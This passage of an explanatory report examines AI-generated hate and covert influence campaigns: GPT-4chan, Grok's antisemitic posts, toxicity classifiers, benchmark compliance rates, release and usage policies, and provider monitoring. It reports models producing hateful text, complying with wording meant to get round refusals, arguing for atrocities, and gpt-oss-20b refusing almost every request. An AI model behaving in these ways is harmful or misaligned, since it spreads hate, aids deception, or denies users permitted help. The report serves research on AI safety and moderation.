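Kilcher then put the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The company at first let it stay, provided that its page carried clear warnings and offered no way to try the model in a browser. After more than 1,000 downloads, the company restricted access. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, wrote that the company would probably have tried to discourage the 4chan experiment if Kilcher had asked, according to Fortune (2022). Hugging Face later disabled access altogether.

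Hundreds of researchers and developers condemned the GPT-4chan project, which Kilcher described as a "prank and light-hearted trolling" (AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*). The safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner saw nothing wrong with building such a model and testing how it behaves, but objected to letting anybody download it (AI Incident Database). In the Hugging Face discussion, Kilcher asked for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a database of swear words did not.

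It is reasonable to question whether restricting the download helped, since the ingredients were public and a capable person could have repeated the work. Restricting one copy could only stop people who lacked the skill or patience to do so, but that is most people. The public availability of the ingredients does not excuse the 30,000 posts, because their readers had not agreed to be part of an experiment.

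The Grok incident of July 2025 required no fine-tuning. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on X. Like other hosted chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider. An update late on 7 July restored some outdated instructions, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Israel National News reports that these instructions told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human" and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

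The update was live for 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online (ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025)). It also called itself "MechaHitler". X deleted some of the posts. xAI apologised, removed the old instructions and began publishing the system prompt.

xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. They were clearly the trigger, but the quoted ones mention neither Hitler nor Jews, so the content must have come from the posts Grok was answering, from its training or from both. Musk seemed to concede some of this on 12 July. After several hours of trying to correct Grok through the system prompt, he wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative).

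### Filtering, refusing and scoring

Developers can try to limit hateful output at three stages. Before training, they can remove hateful text from the data. The engineering manager of Perspective, Google's moderation tool, told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used it to cut harmful training data or to evaluate their models' output (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023).

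Changing a model's training data can substantially reduce its toxic output. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on non-toxic documents, the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text fell from 48 to 23 percent. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs during generation only reduced it to 43 percent, since much abuse contains no banned word. But 23 percent is still high, and anyone with the model's parameters can fine-tune it to produce hateful text again.

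During later training, developers teach the model to decline hateful requests or give a safer answer. If they overdo this, the model may refuse everything. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, encountered this problem in *The Safety Divide*. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 out of 1 for safety largely because it refused nearly every request, and ADL left it out of most of the results.

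OpenAI now measures whether a model's answers follow its policies, regardless of whether the model refuses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. Those tests cover many kinds of harm besides hate, and OpenAI wrote both the policies and the tests.

After the model has written something, a classifier can check it. This is a separate program that gives the text a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold $t$, and the system blocks the text if $s \geq t$. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a day, of which 100 are hateful. With invented but realistic numbers, three thresholds might work out like this:

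| Threshold | Hateful comments blocked | Hateful comments missed | Legitimate comments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks only about 2 percent of legitimate comments. Yet 200 of the 280 comments it blocks are legitimate, because legitimate comments far outnumber hateful ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets through 180 of those legitimate comments, along with 30 more hateful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a classifier can't determine.

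Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. HateBench is a collection of machine-written texts about 34 identity groups, and nearly half of the texts are hateful. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, reran the benchmark and found that Perspective caught 87 percent of the hateful texts, and that 77 percent of the texts it flagged were hateful. Those figures imply that it flagged about 23 percent of the harmless texts. On the imaginary forum, the same error rates would block more than 2,200 legitimate comments to catch 87 hateful ones. The real number should be much lower, because most comments on a forum don't discuss race or religion, but a forum that does discuss them would have a serious problem.

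### What classifiers get wrong

Gehman and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless statements such as "I'm a gay man", partly because they rely heavily on individual words. If a developer filters training data with such a classifier, the data may also contain less writing by Black authors, and the model may handle that writing worse.

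A classifier threshold that works best overall can still work very badly for one group. In their rerun of HateBench, Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each classifier its best overall score. Perspective then flagged 595 texts about gay people as hateful, but 508 of them were not, including one whose writer was glad to be gay. The original study's results did not show this pattern, and Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the thresholds.

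Reliance on words also causes trouble for people who quote abuse to report it or argue against it. For example, in *The Safety Divide*, ADL measured harmful content partly by searching the models' answers for keywords. Its examples for hate speech were "racist", "sexist" and "discriminate", which people often use when condemning racism. By this method, 26 percent of GPT-5's answers contained harmful content, compared with none of GPT-4o's. ADL noted that GPT-5 tended to discuss a stereotype within its answer where GPT-4o would refuse or open with a warning, so GPT-5 may have been marked down for explaining what was wrong with the stereotype. People reviewed some of the answers, but ADL acknowledged that errors may remain.

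Classifiers also miss hatred expressed without rude words. Becker and colleagues describe another benchmark, SoftHateBench, on which many systems that catch open abuse miss hostile arguments made in acceptable language. This matters for opinion text because a calm column arguing that some minority should lose the vote may contain nothing a word-based classifier would detect.

Text from a more capable model also seems harder to judge. On a combined measure of hate caught and false alarms avoided, where 1 is perfect, Perspective scored 0.93 for GPT-3.5's texts and 0.61 for GPT-4's. Part of the drop arises because only 30 percent of the GPT-4 texts were hateful, against 72 percent of the GPT-3.5 texts, and false alarms lower the score more when there is less hate to find.

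Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and describe how much research came to depend on this one proprietary tool. After it closes, nobody will be able to score a new model exactly as Gehman and colleagues scored GPT-2.

### How often do current models comply?

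Becker and colleagues also generated new texts with nine models. Half of their requests were for negative statements about a group and half were for neutral or positive ones. They sent each request both plainly and with wording meant to get round refusals. GPT-5-mini labelled the results, and its labels matched human labels on 88 percent of a 900-text sample. Its most common error was labelling harmless text as hateful.

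Of the 5,508 plain requests, 734 (13 percent) produced hateful text. The rate must have been higher among requests that asked for something negative, possibly as high as 27 percent. Results also varied greatly by model. Across all 1,836 requests to each model, plain or not, GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b and a version of GPT-4 produced no hateful texts, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, produced 1,253.

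GPT-4 wrote 312 hateful texts in the original HateBench study. OpenAI could improve what it served to users, but the downloadable version of Vicuna, an old open-weight model, had not changed and still wrote hundreds of hateful texts.

A model may refuse to help with an atrocity and still write in favour of it. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade a simulated user of 100 plainly harmful statements advocating acts such as torture, mass murder and human trafficking. GPT-4o tried in 59 cases, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in roughly 30 percent. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time.

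*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* later applied the same test to newer models. It found almost no compliance from the GPT and Claude models, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. Most of the test's topics concern violence rather than hatred of a group, but the results are a reasonable guide to whether a model will argue for something indefensible.

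ADL's tests come closer to ordinary use. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats that researchers held with six models between August and October 2025. Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok 21, according to Gizmodo. The scores measure how well a model recognises and rebuts hateful or false theories, not how often it produces hateful output. However, some models did write video scripts claiming that Jews control the central banks, in response to fairly simple requests. In ADL's separate test of 17 open-weight models, a keyword method classified 14 percent of answers to a request for Holocaust denial as harmful, a figure that includes the method's errors.

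A person who wants thousands of hateful posts can generate them with a small model on a home computer. Refusals by the best hosted models mainly stop people who would not bother to run their own model. They also keep chatbots with huge audiences from producing hate by accident, and the Grok incident suggests that this may be the more valuable protection.

### Where contentious opinion ends

Some opinions are hard to classify as either contentious, like "immigration should fall by half", or hateful, like "immigrants are vermin". For example, a column might use crime figures to argue for barring everyone from a particular country. This treats people as suspects because of where they were born, but elected politicians also defend such a policy.

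*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) classifies requests by what the user wants the text for. Requests to explain how disability stereotypes have influenced public policy are acceptable, but requests for help making a joke from a stereotype while avoiding the offensive terms are not. This approach works well for questions about prejudice but less well for opinion columns, because a hateful column and a merely unpopular one have the same purpose, to persuade.

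Kowal and colleagues separated controversial political topics from plainly harmful ones, and most of the models they tested would argue for the controversial positions. Refusing only what nearly everyone condemns is easier to defend than refusing whatever offends somebody, but someone still has to judge the cases in between.

At present, a company or a campaigning organisation usually decides what counts as hateful. ADL's index, for example, divides antisemitism into traditional anti-Jewish tropes and hostility to Zionism. Models did worse in the anti-Zionist category. Some may have missed real prejudice, but people disagree sharply about when opposition to Zionism is antisemitic, so a lower score could also mean that a model drew the line elsewhere.

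Newer classifiers at least make it easier to see the rules for what counts as unacceptable. Users of Perspective could choose a threshold but had to accept its built-in definition of toxicity, which came from people's ratings of comments. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open-weight models that classify text according to a written policy the operator supplies. A newspaper and a support group for abuse survivors could run the same classifier with different rules about quoting slurs, and if they published those rules, their users could challenge them.

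## What can developers build into a model, its release and its terms of use?

A developer can first limit misuse when it decides who can have the model. In 2019, OpenAI publicly tested one approach with GPT-2, which other researchers soon fine-tuned to write arguments.

### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version. The company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the training data and code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this decision to concern that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The misuses it lists include misleading news articles, impersonation and faked social media posts. It also notes that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and then generate reviews for a chosen star rating and product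 category.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected only a few organisations to do so at first, which would give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. It admitted that it was not sure it was right to withhold the full model. In May it began releasing larger versions on a schedule, which it called staged release. The February version had about 120 million parameters. OpenAI released one with about 350 million in May, one with about 770 million in August and the full model in November. Selected partners in AI and security research got the larger versions early.

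When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The best-known deceptive use that year was the Harvard student's experiment with comments on Idaho's Medicaid proposal. But OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies, and few people were looking for machine-written posts at the time. GPT-2 was also poorly suited to writing propaganda. It took several tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

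OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was controversial from the start. Some people compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because there had been little careful argument for it, but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

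A more practical objection is that withholding a model achieves little if someone else publishes a similar one. Salesforce released CTRL two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, which was slightly smaller. Others did follow OpenAI's example for a while. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Hugging Face chose not to release its own large GPT-2 model, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model.

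*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also warns that if the developer picks the outsiders who get early access, those outsiders may keep quiet about unflattering results for fear of losing that access. The report proposes that a neutral "staged release board" pick them instead.

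A staged release also depends on keeping the model's parameters private until the planned date. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the parameters later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the parameters leaked after 12 days.

### Hosted or downloadable

OpenAI kept most of its later models on its own computers and sold access to them, which let it control each use as well as the release. It was strict at first. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that in February 2021 it clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. For a time, developers had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022, and in November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring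 developers to register applications. Since then it has relied on monitoring what customers do.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this and cannot repair their copies. The size of the best open-weight models limits somewhat who can run them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 in July 2026. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), far too much for a home computer. Most users will therefore rent the model from a company that runs it, and one marketplace already listed seven such companies when Willison wrote. Each of them could monitor its customers and turn some away. But an operator would only need to find one that did neither, or use a smaller model, since writing a letter to the editor doesn't require one this large.

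Developers can let people start building detectors without releasing the full model. In May 2019, while the two largest versions of GPT-2 were still unavailable to the public, OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples for each combination of model size and settings so that researchers could study detection and bias. This somewhat weakens the argument that open release helps defenders as much as attackers, which Schiller and colleagues made when they said it would encourage work on detection.

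Open weights help more with other kinds of research. A scientist can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted one, as Google is doing with its toxicity classifier. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* mentions that people can also adapt open models to languages with too little text to support a model of their own. One possible use is a moderation tool. For opinion text, openness benefits researchers a good deal but does very little for the people who receive the text. The editor of a small newspaper needs to know whether "Ervin B. Hoskins" exists, and having the parameters of the model that polished the column would not help with that.

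### What the terms prohibit

Every large provider has rules on what customers may do with its models. OpenAI's current rules took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since 17 December 2024. xAI, the company that made Grok, now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), according to its *Terms of Service*. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from 14 August. For an open-weight model, the nearest equivalent is the licence, such as the one published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*.

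| Developer | False identities | Political campaigning | Mass-produced persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Bans it, along with lobbying | Bans campaign messages at scale, even honest ones |
| Anthropic | Bans fake "personas, accounts, media outlets, or organizations" used to mislead | No general ban | Bans astroturfing, and mass automated messages to voters or officials that hide their artificial origin |
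| Google | Bans impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" in order to deceive | No general ban | Bans spam |
| SpaceXSI | Bans fabricating "identities, credentials, signatures, endorsements" | No general ban | Bans spamming and fake accounts |
| Moonshot AI | Only what the law prohibits | Only what the law prohibits | Only what the law prohibits |

All four hosted providers prohibit deception in some form, but some policies cover the known cases more directly than others. Hoskins never existed, so the operators were not impersonating an individual in Google's sense. Google would have to rely on its general ban on "deceptive actions", or on its rule against claiming that only a human created a text. Anthropic's policy directly prohibits misleading people about where content comes from or "how widely a view is held". It also bans concealing who sponsors a message, which would apply even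 if a real columnist signed the piece and fully agreed with it.

The larger disagreement is about honest persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write different letters for different groups of voters, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent", or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. The rule applies to every user, not just official campaigns. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, which is much the same reason it gave for holding back GPT-2.

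In 2025, Anthropic replaced its blanket restrictions on political content with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*.

Anthropic's approach is fairer to a campaign with a good cause and no money for writers, but OpenAI's is easier to enforce because a provider can see that an account has produced 5,000 versions of one letter. It usually can't see whether the campaign will put its own name on them. However, OpenAI's definition leaves out issues that are not on a ballot, such as a rule on gas furnaces. OpenAI's policy would prohibit mass emails to an air quality board about such a rule only if they counted as lobbying, which OpenAI bans but does not define on the same page.

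Both companies can also relax their rules for particular customers. Anthropic can negotiate different terms with some governments. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case and gives national security as an example. Governments run some of the operations the rules are meant to prevent, so it matters who gets these exceptions.

The Kimi K3 licence lets people use the model "without restriction" as long as they obey the law and meet some commercial conditions. A company that earns more than $20 million a year and rents the model out to others needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, but someone using it to write 20,000 fake letters does not. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that American officials could restrict such an agreement with an American hosting company more easily than a free download, because the agreement is plainly a business transaction.

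Other open-weight developers have attached rules about deception. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibits disinformation, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human, and the Llama 4 policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, has the same wording. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, moved to models based on Llama 3 despite the policy. In August 2026 Meta released a newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). This standard software licence doesn't list forbidden uses.

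### The same request, honest or not

Developers also train models to refuse requests that break the rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers describe this as a purpose of training on human feedback. Meta's report on Llama 2, for example, listed the risks this training was meant to reduce, and the list closely matched the model's use policy. The examples included terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, which a model can often recognise from the request, whereas a false byline is much harder to recognise.

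A retired teacher in Florida and the Iranian operators behind Hoskins could send a model the same request, word for word, for a 600-word column arguing that a war is costing American families too much. The deception happens later, when the operators attach a false name to the column. If the model has only the request to go on, it has to treat both users alike, and extra training won't help it tell them apart. Even if one such request in 1,000 were deceptive, refusing them all would turn away 999 honest writers to stop one operator, who could then write the column some other way.

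Refusal works when the user reveals the purpose. In February 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026).

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes people using accounts that probably originated in China to have ChatGPT write short comments criticising American tariffs and technology policy. Millions of Americans hold those opinions, and a request for such a comment looks harmless by itself. The same people had also used the accounts to ask for help with work reports and with designing systems to monitor social media, so an account's full history offered more evidence of misuse than any single request.

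The results of refusal tests depend heavily on what the testers ask for. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, used by Kowal and colleagues, measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. Its results on torture and human trafficking show whether a model will argue for practices that are plainly wrong. Models usually have no reason to refuse requests about ordinary policy questions, and in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots attempted the assigned persuasion task in every conversation.

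Anthropic has tried to test for deceptive purposes more directly. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 prompts. Half are harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to every prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 percent).

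The models did worse in longer simulated conversations that followed the steps of an influence operation, with invented personas and fabricated content. Opus responded appropriately in 94 percent of cases and Sonnet in 90 percent. But an operator can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, 12 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. The true odds could be higher or lower, because attempts by one person are not independent and the deployed models have extra monitoring.

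Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without a person directing each step. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic thought even these two models would still need substantial human direction. The results without safeguards give some idea of what to expect when open-weight models reach the same level, because users can remove those models' safeguards by fine-tuning.

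Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models. The tests also provide little evidence about requests like the retired teacher's column, because a test needs a right answer, and the right answer to that request depends on facts outside the conversation.

### Persuasion and the Preparedness Framework

Developers can also measure how persuasive a model is before release and hold it back if it is too persuasive. OpenAI once committed to this in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for in new models. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI said it would not deploy a model that still rated "high" on any of them after safeguards.

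In April 2025 the company took persuasion off the list. It had narrowed the framework to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and concluded that persuasion did not fit that definition. It said it would address persuasion through its ban on political campaigning, its guidelines for model behavior and its investigations of misuse.

There is a reasonable case for this. The ability to persuade is hard to separate from the ability to write and explain well, so limiting one would probably limit the other. A persuasive model also does little damage without an audience, and most of the influence operations OpenAI has exposed had hardly any. A survey experiment before release would not have shown which columns would get past an editor.

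But a standard based on deaths and economic damage is a poor way to judge harm to an election or to public debate, which could be serious without causing much of either. The change also replaced a test before release with rules that OpenAI can enforce only after release, and only on its own service. Four months later, OpenAI published the open-weight gpt-oss models. People can run downloaded models outside that service, so testing before release is the developer's last opportunity to limit misuse.

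New evidence has also appeared since April 2025, including the contests in which models out-argued champion debaters. Outside researchers did much of the measuring on models that were already public. OpenAI's decision still looks defensible for single columns and posts, but much less so for chatbots that hold long conversations with people who trust them.

### Is the toolmaker responsible?

A company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model chooses which features to offer. Rytr, a small American company, sold an AI writing assistant with a "Testimonial & Review" feature. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of breaking the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC said in its complaint that the feature produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little user input. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside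 Rytr order*, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC thought the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake ones.

Rytr settled, and an order of 16 December 2024 barred it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two Republican commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman after the change of administration. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC had to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. On 22 December the agency cancelled the Rytr order, which was its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and Mark Meador made the decision as the only sitting members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

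The legal question was when a supplier is responsible for a customer's deception. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises three situations in which it can be:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive, with no honest use.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

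The order finds that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr had not written any false advertising itself, and its tool had an honest use, since a real customer could ask for a first draft and edit it. The complaint also did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using the reviews to deceive people, or even that anyone had published them. A second charge, that the service was unfair to consumers, failed partly because the complaint did not show a likely injury.

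Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the original theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a pencil manufacturer never learns what its customers write, while Rytr had records of how many reviews each subscriber had generated. No individual could honestly review tens of thousands of products in a month. An agency with thousands of clients might conceivably draft that many reviews for real customers, but such a volume is at least a reason for the company to ask the subscriber about it.

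Ferguson and Meador's argument about the missing evidence was stronger. The FTC had not traced a single Rytr review to a shop's website, and a permanent ban on a type of product should probably require at least that. The decision does not protect businesses that post fake reviews, and a toolmaker that has reason to know what its customers are doing can still be liable. A future commission with better evidence could bring a similar case.

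## How are deceptive campaigns caught after release?

Deceptive campaigns tend to leave traces in several places, and nobody holds all of them. Rytr recorded how many reviews each subscriber generated, but not where those reviews went. In the case of the seven invented freelancers, OpenAI had the operators' instructions in Persian, editors had polished columns from apparently American writers, and social media companies had the writers' accounts.

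| | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts, drafts, account details | What users do with the text afterwards |
| Social media platform | Posts, timing, devices, logins | The instructions behind a post, and activity on other platforms |
| Editor or agency | The submission, the claimed name, the sender's address | What the same sender submits elsewhere |
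| Outside researcher | Public posts on many sites | Private data such as logins and prompts |

*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes how platforms and researchers depend on each other. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. A platform might be confident from login and device data that a network operated from China, but often could not tell who ran it or whether the government was involved. Researchers lacked this data but could follow an operation across platforms.

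Comparing texts can reveal a deceptive campaign even when each text looks harmless alone. On 11 September 2025, websites posing as independent local newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. Anthropic connected about 70 such sites to a single Claude account and traced the operation to a French advertising agency.

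Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, tried to automate this kind of comparison. Grimme planted GPT-written messages among real posts, ran a detector on each message, and then looked for patterns across users, times and topics. The method recovered the clear patterns among the planted campaigns. It also found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordination in posts about the 2024 US presidential election, but that result is less certain because nobody knows which of those posts belonged to a campaign.

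Companies can also pass leads to one another. OpenAI's August 2026 case against the International Burke Institute began with generated social media posts that led investigators to the institute's website, where they found an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the article was probably a machine translation. OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta also reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites.

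### How providers monitor accounts

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, describes a combination of software and human review. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag possible violations, and users can report them too. Staff may then review the flagged material, and the company can warn the user, limit the account or close it.

Flagging deceptive campaigns is difficult because many of their operators' requests are ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translating a text and creating a website in a "gray zone", since either could be innocent or part of an operation. More context makes such requests easier to judge. When OpenAI reviews possible threats of violence, its staff look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss a user's intent (OpenAI). The same approach makes sense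 for influence operations.

Operators use Claude to plan campaigns, choose targets and write material, so Anthropic says it may find them before they publish anything, and earlier than a social media company can. After publication, it has to rely on public research, press reports and data from other companies. After an investigation, Anthropic bans the accounts, updates its detection systems to recognize the operators' habits and shares identifying details with other companies. It also finds operations through outside tips. One from the research group All Eyes on Wagner led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and one from OpenAI led it to a campaign in Kenya.

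Many operators reveal themselves. The users behind three Iranian operations hid their locations with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but then named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. In the Russian case that OpenAI reported alongside the seven freelancers, operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut "helped get them caught", according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). More careful operators are presumably harder to find, so the published cases may make monitoring look more effective than it is.

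### What a ban achieves

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That total covers every kind of violation, and one person can have several accounts. One man in Bangladesh who generated fake political news used 29 Claude accounts.

Some operations come back after a ban. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes the return of the Iranian operation that the company had stopped in August 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how the Russian-linked Stop News also returned and used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

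Refusing a request or banning a user doesn't necessarily stop a campaign. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the same user asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staff also used AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers.

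Providers can't see how people use downloaded models, so their reports cover an unknown share of deceptive campaigns. Some operators still use hosted models when they have alternatives. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), OpenAI noted the irony of Chinese operators using an American model to criticise American AI, and said it could not determine why they did. Convenience and better English are plausible reasons, but both will matter less as open-weight models improve.

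A ban forces an operator to find new accounts or another tool, and a public report can warn editors about names they might otherwise trust. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. But most of the operations it found drew little or no genuine engagement, so many of those it stopped early would probably have failed anyway. A ban is most useful when an operation already has a way to reach readers, as the seven freelancers did.

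### Who checks the companies?

Outsiders can verify only part of what a provider reports. Journalists can look at a fake institute's website, for example. Fortune used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to establish that the Burke site had published nothing before October 2025. But journalists can't examine the prompts or the evidence that connects an account to Russia.

Platforms once shared more data with independent researchers. In October 2022, Twitter released posts from six fake networks aimed at the US midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta's group and the Atlantic Council found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 percent, had received no likes. Without that analysis, the number of tweets would have seemed much more alarming.

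DiResta says that platforms often released such data before politicians recast the work as censorship. DiResta helped run one of the accused projects, so has a stake in the argument, but the 2022 figures show why outside analysis is useful. The US government also does less of this work now. In the introduction to the discussion *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Dean Jackson says that the government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations.

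Independent checks matter more when a company has an interest in the findings. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers foreign criticism of data centres, which OpenAI needs, and false claims that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI linked the accounts making those claims to a Chinese campaign partly because accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, and X had suspended the accounts independently, but OpenAI was still investigating a campaign against itself.

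Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to publish such reports regularly, as social media companies now do. That would give researchers and journalists more leads. But to make the reports verifiable, providers would also have to let selected outsiders examine the underlying evidence, with ordinary users' details removed. Anthropic already publishes some of the web domains and account names from its cases, so others can at least check the publicly visible part of those campaigns.

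### The privacy cost

Monitoring works by examining what people type. OpenAI has said that it uses personal data, including prompts, to prevent misuse, and that software and human reviewers monitor activity (Gizmodo). Reading a whole conversation is more intrusive than reading one request. People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their politics, and a company looking for covert campaigns has to look especially closely at political conversations.

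Some warning signs, such as VPN use, also fit people with good reason to hide. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so Iranian dissidents and government propagandists both need a VPN to use Claude.

In the first half of 2026, users appealed about 398,000 bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or roughly 11 percent of the appeals. The share of all bans that were wrong could be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It could also be higher, because some people with a good case may have opened an account with another company instead of appealing.

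### Antiwar.com's investigation

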